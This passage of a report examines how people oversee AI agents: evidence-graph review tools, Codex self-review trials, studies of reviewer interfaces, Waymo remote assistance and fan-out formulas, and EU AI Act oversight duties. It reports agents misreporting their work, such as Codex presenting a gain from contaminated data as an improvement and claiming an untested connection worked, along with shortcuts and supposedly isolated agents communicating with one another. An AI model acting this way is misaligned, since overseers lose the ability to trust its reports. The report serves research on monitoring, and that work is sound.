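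The scores on real sessions are modest. The best result with EBG was 0.518, which could mean fully identifying about half the decisions or partly identifying nearly all of them. GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse with EBG and chose weaker supporting evidence. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash became slightly worse at finding missing requirements, and it explained changes better with RepoGraph, an older method for navigating code, than with EBG.

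Many of these differences are too small to mean much. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of 0.013 on real sessions amounts to full marks on one or two more sessions out of 100. The consistent improvement in locating changes is stronger evidence that EBG works.

EBG may also be more useful for long records. Averaged over three models, reviewers without EBG cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. With EBG, the figure for the longest third rose to 53%.

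Better organisation can't solve the whole problem. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models that used EBG. On real sessions, the relevant evidence was always in the model's input, so the model failed to recognise its importance. All eight models ran with reasoning switched off or set to low, and a higher setting might improve their judgement.

### False alarms and missed decisions

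In the main test, the reviewers' instructions also stated that every real session contained an important decision and that every SilentSwap program contained exactly five changes. An operator returning to a finished run would not have this information.

A separate test mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth reporting with 50 that did not. With EBG, GLM-5.3 raised alerts for 54% of the sessions with such a decision and 16% of those without one. Without EBG, it raised alerts for 46% and 36%. GPT-5.6 Luna with EBG raised alerts for 94% of the sessions with such a decision, but also for 84% of those without one.

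Important decisions are probably rarer than one session in two. If a share *p* of sessions contain one, and the reviewer raises an alert for a share *T* of those and a share *F* of the rest, the share of alerts that are genuine is

*pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose 10 out of 100 sessions contain an important decision. GLM-5.3 with EBG would raise about 20 alerts, of which about five would be genuine. At ten minutes per alert, an operator would finish in a little over three hours, far less time than it would take to read all 100 sessions. But the 80 sessions without an alert would still contain about five important decisions, so the absence of an alert lowers the chance that a session contains one only from 10% to about 6%. GPT-5.6 Luna would miss fewer than one important decision, but it would flag 85 of the 100 sessions for the operator to review.

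### Five trials in Codex

Sun and colleagues also connected EBG to OpenAI's Codex so that the agent reviewed its own work at set moments, such as before reporting a result. They adapted five research tasks from publicly documented problems and ran each task once with the review and once without.

In one task, extra training data raised a classifier's score from 86 to 90 correct answers out of 120. Codex delivered this as an improvement without the review, but with the review it found that eight of the 80 extra examples were altered copies of the scoring data, and it kept the original version. In another task, Codex reported that a connection to an outside service worked. The review showed that the test had reused a stored response and never contacted the service.

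A third task called for the best setting but did not specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of real cases found) mattered more. Without the review, Codex assumed accuracy and explained this only after choosing. With the review, it asked the user before choosing. The user also picked accuracy, so asking did not change the priority in this case, but it left the decision with the user.

These demonstrations are encouraging, but every task contained a known problem and each comparison is based on a single pair of runs. The review also came with checklists and reminders, which may have helped as much as the graph.

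### Whether people make better decisions

AgentMonBench's main limitation is that it tests how well models point things out to people, but not whether people then make better decisions. An operator might ignore a correct alert, or trust a wrong one because it comes with evidence.

Studies with human users give reason for caution. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people checking a web-browsing agent's work. In the first, the agent calculated how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

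The second study tested different summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. But participants often explained their mistakes by saying the agent's process had looked reasonable. A tidy graph of behaviours could mislead reviewers in the same way.

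The researchers then built the list into a new interface and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in their wrong answer than with the old interface. The study was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but an interface that makes people faster and more confident without making them more accurate could do harm.

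In October, Suh and colleagues tested a different display, Atlas, which draws a long research run as a tree with the goal at its root. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and links connect each decision to the papers and experiments it produced. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on questions from their own work, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. The agent worked for about 84 minutes per run and produced an average of 170 items.

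On a seven-point scale, the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Reported workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. The ordinary window contained the same abandoned options, but participants had trouble finding them in a long transcript. Rearranging the information was therefore enough to make the review feel easier.

The study did not check whether the participants' conclusions were right. Participants also had the same time limit with both displays, so the study can't show whether Atlas saves time. Given the results of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, higher ratings alone are weak evidence of better review.

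### What research agents do after the user leaves

Even a full record may not show how the user's instructions shaped the result. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave research agents pairs of requests that differed in one fact about the user, then let the agents work without further help. In one pair, a student wanted a two-week backpacking itinerary for Southeast Asia, and only the last sentence changed, from "I am male" to "I am female".

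Liu and colleagues measured how far each pair's searches and final reports differed in the direction of that fact. A score of 1 means that each side of the pair leans fully towards its own user, and 0 means no difference in direction. The average was 0.15 for searches and 0.83 for final reports. These scores suggest that agents often did similar research for both users and tailored the advice when they wrote it up. The two scores have no common scale, so their ratio doesn't measure how much more personal the reports were.

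This can be sensible, since both students need to know about trains and visas. But a report that fits an operator's situation does not prove that the agent researched that situation, so it is worth asking which source supports the tailored part of the advice.

Drafts would rarely have given the operator a chance to step in before the research was over. In 84 of the 86 runs that included both searching and a saved draft, the agent saved its first draft after its last search.

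Models did nearly all the grading in this study, and they could classify only 63% of the pairs of final reports. The human check was also limited. The paper lists 312 items per round, but its results are scaled up from an audit of 13 items, and the two main human reviewers agreed on eight of those.

### Whether a summary is one more thing to trust

How much an operator can trust a summary depends partly on its sources. Atlas's instructions require the agent to record its decisions and the options it set aside, and the tree uses these notes. The tree might therefore omit a choice the agent didn't recognise as one, such as a limit of 20 samples. EBG works from the code and the session record rather than the agent's account, but a model still selects what to bring to the operator's attention.

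A second view of an agent's work can help users catch errors in the first. During a week of free use, one Atlas user read a chat summary that suggested an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset. Another user was unsure how Atlas had clustered papers. Suh and colleagues warn that such a display can become as hard to understand as the agent's work.

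Summaries can save a lot of reading if the operator uses them to decide what to open and then checks the original evidence. But it is risky to assume that anything a summary leaves out is safe. The wholesaler's sales manager could check the merges a reviewer flagged, then a random sample of the ones it did not flag. Mistakes in the sample would show that the reviewer is missing too much.

Some checks don't require a summary. The researcher in the scoring example could keep the original scoring script where the agent can't edit it, and run it on the new answers in the morning. If the score under exact matching is still 62%, the researcher will know within minutes that the rise came from the change in marking.

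## How many agents one person can supervise: remote assistance for driverless cars

Answering an agent's questions and reviewing its work take time, which limits how many agents one person can supervise. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published some of the figures needed to study this limit. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars.

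When a car's software is uncertain about a scene, it can send a question to staff in an operations centre. The software keeps control of the car and can reject their advice. The staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A separate team in the United States handles harder jobs, such as coordinating with emergency services.

For most of a trip, nobody approves the car's decisions or monitors them. The staff depend on the car to recognise when it needs help, so they can't correct a mistake it doesn't notice.

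The ratio of 43 to one doesn't show how much help a car needs, because some cars are parked at any given moment and some staff may be waiting for questions. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless vehicle companies, found that all of them refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo has 70 people on duty around the clock, who work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Its cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week, so the staff can spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride.

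### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise at once. It comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and uses two averages. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long one intervention takes. Each agent then needs a share IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time, and the number of such shares that fit into the whole is

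FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can supervise seven such agents, with no time left for anything else. The person spends five minutes on each in turn and returns to the first after 35 minutes, just as it needs attention again.

It also leaves no slack. If all seven agents stop at once, the last one waits 30 minutes while the operator helps the other six. At full fan-out, this longest wait always equals the neglect time, because (FO − 1) × IT = NT.

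| Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out | Longest wait if all stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 | 30 minutes |
| 600 minutes | 100 minutes | 7 | 10 hours |
| 600 minutes | 20 minutes | 31 | 10 hours |
| 600 minutes | 5 minutes | 121 | 10 hours |

When agents run 20 times longer, one person can supervise more of them only if the time spent reviewing each run grows by a smaller factor. Sumner could supervise about 64 agents during the Bun port because tests and reviewing agents did most of the checking, so he spent little time on each agent.

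A person who read everything their agents wrote could not achieve a high fan-out. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that coding agents produce 34–47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while an adult reads about 5.3. Each minute of continuous output would take more than six minutes to read, which gives a fan-out below 1.2. The actual fan-out would be somewhat higher because agents also spend time waiting for tests and other tools.

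The formula also gives a rough idea of how independent Waymo's cars must be. Suppose every car is on the road and each answer takes 30 seconds. One person could then handle 43 cars only if each car drove for about 21 minutes between questions, and that person would have no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. For one person to stay at 70%, each car would have to drive for about 30 minutes between questions.

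### Experiments with robots and drones

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested how performance changes with the number of robots. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. Each session lasted eight minutes, and any robot still in the maze at the end was lost.

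The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots than smaller teams, so the best size was between four and six. Teams of eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although the larger teams fetched more of the objects deep in the maze.

The formula did not predict this limit consistently. With two robots, people tended to micromanage, changing the robots' routes before they needed help, which shortened the measured neglect time. With eight, people left each robot alone for longer, and the same formula gave a higher fan-out. An operator who times their work with two agents may therefore underestimate how many they could manage. But people also became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew, and the formula does not account for this.

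Faster robots did not always get much more done. In *Fan-out*, a 2004 study by Olsen and Wood, people in groups of eight each had 18 simulated robots to direct through mazes. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of a person's robots in motion. When they tripled the speed of the simplest robots, which stopped at every obstacle, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89. The robots' combined speed (speed multiplied by the number moving) rose by only about 5%, because they reached obstacles sooner and then waited for instructions.

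Robots that could bounce off obstacles made better use of the extra speed, but their combined speed still less than doubled when they were made five times faster. Faster software agents could have a similar problem if each result still needs as much review.

Cummings and Mitchell studied why vehicles wait. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions. The drones followed planned missions, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Delays in which a drone needed help but the participant hadn't noticed averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for delays in which a drone waited while the participant helped another. The researchers added both kinds of delay to the formula as waiting time (WT):

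FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

In the earlier example, if an agent typically waits ten minutes for the operator's attention, fan-out drops from seven to three. In the busier sessions of the experiment, including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36–67%. The drop was smallest for a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Even with this system, people failed to notice when a plan needed changing.

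These percentages are rough, because only three people used each version of the system. Everyone also supervised four drones, so the study estimated capacity without testing larger or smaller teams. When Crandall and Cummings applied the revised formula to their own data, its predictions were more consistent than the original formula's but too low.

Agents can shorten unnoticed delays by stopping and sending a clear request, as Waymo's cars do. This works only for problems the agent detects.

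### Developers with several coding agents

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at their own research organisation within Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight said they usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. The most they had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one person who sent small, isolated jobs to as many as 20 agents in the cloud. A developer who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

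These figures describe the habits of experienced users, and don't show how many agents would have produced the best work. To test whether better tools could help, the researchers then had sixteen developers do short coding tasks with and without ParallelPilot, which adds a planning screen, a log of each agent's work, and a dashboard that shows which agents need input. With it, the developers completed tickets (small, defined jobs) at a 63% higher rate and ran an average of one more agent at their busiest moment.

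Participants also reported spending less effort on tracking agents and switching between them, but they reported no significant improvement in their control over the agents or their success at redirecting them. With 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Its clearest evidence is that the tool helped people keep more agents busy, which does not show that it helped them correct the agents' work.

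One reason may be that a dashboard can't supply everything the operator has forgotten. Olsen and Goodrich divide an intervention into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. They suspected that the effort of understanding each new situation was the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. In the example with seven agents, an intervention takes five minutes if the operator remembers the task. If the operator needs another five minutes each time to recover the context, fan-out falls to four.

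Catching up on each agent is likely to get harder as the number of agents grows, because more will have happened since the operator last looked at it. Software can help by choosing which agent to show next, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that a poor measure of need can waste the operator's attention. Their example is a security system that selects cameras by movement and keeps showing the guard trees blowing in the wind.

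### When requests arrive together

The basic formula assumes that agents need help one at a time, each just as the operator becomes free. A standard queueing model instead lets the seven agents' running times and the operator's answering times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 30 and five minutes. In this model, a request waits about eight minutes on average before the operator starts on it. An average of 4.9 agents are working at any moment, compared with six under perfect timing. The operator is also idle about 18% of the time, because sometimes no agent needs help and at other times several do at once.

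Waiting becomes much worse when one event causes many agents to ask for help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked during smaller outages.

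In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total doesn't measure how many cars were waiting for an answer.

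The consequences were serious in a few cases. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. (Waymo's filing shows that SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is the number of stops.) City dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

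Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits the published account, since the cars were designed to wait for an answer and the company couldn't answer quickly enough.

A fairly small rise in demand can overwhelm a team that was coping. Suppose that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive 14, which keeps them busy 70% of the time. If a power cut doubles the requests to 28 a minute, the queue grows by eight every minute. After half an hour, 240 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait 12 minutes. A few extra staff would slow the queue's growth, but stopping it would take at least 40% more capacity.

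Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so the cars there have more context and request fewer confirmations. One decision can then replace many separate answers, as when Sumner changed a workflow instead of correcting files one by one. The wholesaler's sales manager could do the same with seven agents, each cleaning one branch's records. If all seven are likely to ask about married couples who share an account, the manager can answer them all with one written rule.

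In San Francisco, the overload was visible because cars stopped in the street. Overload can be harder to see when reviewers respond by approving requests faster, as tired people may do with permission prompts, because the queue stays short even as the checks become worthless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through. A company should therefore measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch as well as how quickly they answer.

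### Which questions to ask and answer first

Agents can also shorten the queue by finding some answers themselves. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent lacks one detail and can search existing records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

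Let *p* be the chance that the records contain the answer, and *α* the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

If *p* and *α* are both 50%, the first search has a 25% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 17% chance, and after two, 10%. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records, so at some point asking becomes the better choice.

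An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply. It can also keep looking for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it finds it. But if it asks something it could have looked up, it may delay another agent whose question only the person can answer.

Scoring each agent separately can miss the best order for answering, because that order depends on the whole set of waiting questions. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. They tested this method on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, using a total penalty for delay, searching, interruption and answering. The method's average penalty was within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18–31% lower than under three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average penalty in a trial where language-model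 agents handled purchasing tasks.

A simpler rule works if the agents have nothing else to do, only the person can answer, and every answer takes the same time. The person should start with the task where delay does the most harm. A Waymo car blocking an ambulance would come before one waiting on an empty street.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

The model assumes that every answer from a person is correct. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport safety investigator, describes a case where the person's answer was wrong.

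On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out to pick up students. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

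Investigators have not yet determined why the staff member gave the wrong answer, so the incident is not evidence that the person was supervising too many cars. Senator Markey's office asks whether a slow connection contributed. That seems unlikely, because the bus remained stationary while several cars passed, and Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres.

Waymo says its cars can reject advice from remote staff, but this car followed it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard is hard to rely on because a car that asks for help when it can't tell whether a bus's signals are active may also be unable to tell that the answer is wrong.

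In this case, the car had stopped correctly, and then a person's answer led it to break the law. When a wrong answer could endanger a child, a company could require two people to agree before the car moves. This would at least double the staff time for those questions and reduce fan-out, the number of cars each person can supervise, but keeping that number high is a poor reason to accept a single quick answer.

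### Agents that affect one another

The fan-out formula treats each agent as separate, as did Crandall and Cummings in their experiment and Wang and colleagues in their model. But driverless cars share roads, and one stopped car can block another. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, notes that some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco power cut. Clearing the street might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

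Blocked cars can also create more requests. Suppose that each request leads to an average of *r* further requests, because the waiting car obstructs others. If *r* is below 1, one original request eventually produces a total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

requests. That is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if *r* is 0.9. If *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit until something else changes, such as the company taking cars off the road. Slow answers make this more likely, because a car that waits longer has more time to block others.

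Software agents can interfere with each other too, as they did in the shared folder during the Bun port. Separate workspaces help, but operators should check that the separation works. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

For the wholesaler, seven agents cleaning the records of seven branches are separate only if they share no records or rules. If one agent changes a shared list of company names, it can alter merges in the other six branches, and the manager will have to review all seven together. A five-minute check of each branch may then miss the problem, because the records of a customer with accounts at two branches can look correct in each until somebody compares them.

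## Human oversight as a legal duty: the EU AI Act

Most companies decide for themselves how many agents one person supervises, and how closely. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, restricts that choice for uses it classifies as high-risk. Companies will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and assign the oversight to people able to do it, though the Act doesn't limit how many agents one person can supervise.

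A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices. It can also qualify because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The list covers ranking applicants for warehouse jobs but not the wholesaler's clean-up of customer records.

The Act divides the duties between the provider (the company that supplies the system under its own name) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). A wholesaler that buys a screening agent is the deployer, and the recruiter who runs the agent is its operator.

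### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 is the Act's main rule on human oversight. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to do five things:

1. understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on its output
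3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting it is used in. The provider can build them into the system, specify steps for the deployer to take, or both.

The list does not require a person to approve each action. A recruiter could approve every rejection (in the loop) or watch the rankings and step in when needed (on the loop). The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as identifying someone by their face in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

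Overriding an agent is harder than overriding software that only gives advice. A recruiter can stop an agent that has emailed 1,900 rejections, but can't recall the emails. The provider could solve this by having the agent hold all rejections until the recruiter releases them.

The duty on automation bias is fairly weak, because people can be aware of a bias without resisting it. A warning above the list of applicants might satisfy the wording without changing the recruiter's decisions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard this requirement is to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider has little control over an employer who expects one recruiter to review 400 applications in a morning.

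### What the deployer must add

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. In the May 2026 version on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must use the system as the provider instructs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights.

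The instructions for use work like the rules an operator gives an agent, except that the provider writes them. If the provider states in them that it tested the agent only on English CVs, the wholesaler should not use the agent to rank Polish ones.

Article 26 also covers some of the trusted evidence an operator supplies. Where the deployer controls the input data, the data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. An old job description that still demands a forklift licence would not meet this standard if the job no longer involves a forklift. But the article does not mention the age or origin of data, which are important for runbooks and network measurements. The duty also applies only to data the deployer controls. Applicants write their own CVs, and one of them could hide an instruction to the agent in the text.

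Under the Act, a system's treatment depends on its "intended purpose", which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that a deployer who changes that purpose so that the system becomes high-risk can take on a provider's obligations. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a legal commentary, gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. A manager who switches a general office agent from booking travel to ranking applicants could make the employer responsible for Article 14 as well as Article 26.

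The high-risk rules may also apply to the supplier of the office agent. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent choosing job candidates.

### When the duties begin and how they apply to agents

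These high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The lawmakers blamed delays in setting up national authorities and writing technical standards.

A company that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Providers therefore had no such standard for human oversight.

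The Act also exempts systems first sold before the deadline from the new duties. For example, a provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a screening agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same design after the deadline. The exemption ends when the provider changes the design significantly, which may happen soon because agents are new products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

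The July law also softened a general duty on AI literacy. Companies must take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 is stricter and requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, which have no separate category. An agent with a high-risk purpose will therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements. Transparency rules have applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

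Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May, adding a human reviewer does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk, because its purpose stays the same. If several linked agents together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission treats them as one system, so a provider can't avoid the duties by splitting the work among them. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans separate ones on how to comply. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has already published advice on Article 14 in its *Human oversight guideline*, which is based on the 2024 text of the Act.

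### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose the wholesaler advertises 20 warehouse jobs and receives 2,000 applications. It buys an agent that reads the CVs, scores each applicant and passes the best 100 to a recruiter. The European Commission's list of examples, *Employment*, treats this kind of ranking as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because the scores are a main input to their decision. An agent that only scheduled the interviews would be exempt.

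The table applies Articles 14 and 26 to the screening agent. The details are illustrations, since the Act states the duties in general terms.

| Duty | Provider | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding limits | State which jobs and languages the agent can handle, and flag unusual scores | Stay within those limits and appoint a trained recruiter |
| Automation bias | Remind the recruiter of known errors when showing scores | Allow enough time to question the scores |
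| Interpreting output | Show which parts of a CV affected its score | Make sure the recruiter can use this information |
| Overriding | Let the recruiter restore a rejected applicant | Give the recruiter authority to do so |
| Stopping | Make the agent halt without sending any more emails | Suspend use if a serious risk appears, and tell the provider and the authorities |
| Input data | Describe the data the agent needs | Supply relevant and representative data where it has control |
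| Records and notice | Have the agent log its work automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants about the agent |

The employer must also tell workers' representatives and affected staff before using such a system at the workplace, for instance to choose among employees who apply for promotion.

A recruiter could do most of this and still read only the 100 shortlisted applications. Suppose that the agent wrongly rejects 3% of the other 1,900 applicants, or 57 people. If the recruiter reads a random sample of *n* rejected applications, the chance of finding at least one of these people is about

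1 − 0.97^*n*

which is 95% for a sample of 100. At five minutes each, the sample takes a little over eight hours. The Act doesn't prescribe such a check, but a recruiter who never sees a rejected application can hardly detect anomalies in the rejections. An employer who allows no time for it has arguably failed to provide the necessary support.

### How a duty can protect a bad system

Mitchell and colleagues build on work by Ben Green, who surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are unable to perform the required oversight. The policies fail to help and also do harm, because the presence of an overseer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable.

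For example, suppose the screening agent gives low scores to people who took time off to raise children. If it worked alone, the wholesaler's management might refuse to buy it. If a recruiter oversees it, the provider can defend the agent by citing the override button, and management can cite the recruiter, even though the scores still determine who gets an interview. The applicants could then be worse off than if the law had never offered this reassurance.

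Green's survey predates today's agents, but later evidence supports its premise. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, the institution would have to justify its use, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats human oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a recruiter is not supposed to make up for a badly built agent. The Commission also recognises in its hiring examples that human review can be a formality. In one, a person officially reviews each background-check file, but the software's risk rating largely determines who advances, and the Commission classifies that software as high-risk. But Article 14 sets no minimum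 share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a company might formally comply with a reviewer who misses most of them.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) object that companies expect users to catch agents' failures without giving them the means to do it. They argue that to oversee a system, people must understand it, see what it does, be able to control its behaviour and have a chance to intervene in time. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Such people risk becoming "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures that others caused.

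They therefore want builders to make agents' work easier to inspect and steer, and deployers to provide time, training, authority and access to records after an incident. Their evidence comes partly from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on research tasks. Agents there sometimes appeared to finish a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The fieldwork shows why experts need to see how an agent reached a result, but it does not measure how much the recommended tools would improve their supervision.

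### How strong the evidence of lost skill is

The overseers Green describes are unable to do the job from the start. Mitchell and colleagues, like Bainbridge before them, argue that even capable overseers get worse at it. The problem may be greater for a trainee recruiter who has always worked with the agent and never learned to read CVs well.

The chatbot research they cite is weak evidence for this. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but it did not measure skill at supervising agents. Other studies found that users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, which shows misplaced trust but not necessarily a loss of ability.

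Research on developers who supervise coding agents is more relevant. Experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, and some felt so distant from the code that even simple faults were hard to fix. They also relied too much on agents when working in an unfamiliar programming language. These findings show weak supervision, but not that the same people used to supervise better. A convincing test would measure how many planted errors people catch before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues describe no evidence of this kind.

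Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor supervision could make agents worse through a feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train and evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. This risk is plausible, but it is not an observed effect.

### Why the duties may still help

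An applicant whom the agent wrongly rejected needs a human overseer who can review the case and change the decision. Article 26 requires the employer to assign overseers who have authority over the system. It also places the legal duty on the employer, not the individual recruiter. This gives the recruiter some protection from being blamed for failures they had little control over, though an employer may still blame a member of staff internally.

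Legal duties could also lead to better products. The conditions that Passi and Singh set out closely resemble Article 14's list, and a legal duty gives providers a stronger reason to spend money on meeting them. An employer comparing two screening agents could ask each provider to show how a recruiter would spot a wrongly rejected applicant. The Act's effect on products is still unknown because the duties don't start until December 2027.

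The critics still want people to supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervision will be necessary even with better-aligned models, because agents will still fail when they have to serve people with different and sometimes conflicting needs. They consider better tools necessary but insufficient, since no interface can make up for a reviewer who is tired or lacks expertise. Their argument supports stricter duties on employers as well as providers.

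### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from research on automation and human-computer interaction and add a few of their own, but their paper doesn't test any of them. The table shows how four of the main remedies might work with the screening agent.

| Remedy | Use with the screening agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The recruiter rates an applicant before seeing the agent's score | Researchers have tested it with earlier AI decision aids |
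| Rotation and breaks | Recruiters alternate between checking scores and interviewing | Based on research into fatigue, with no reported trial on agents |
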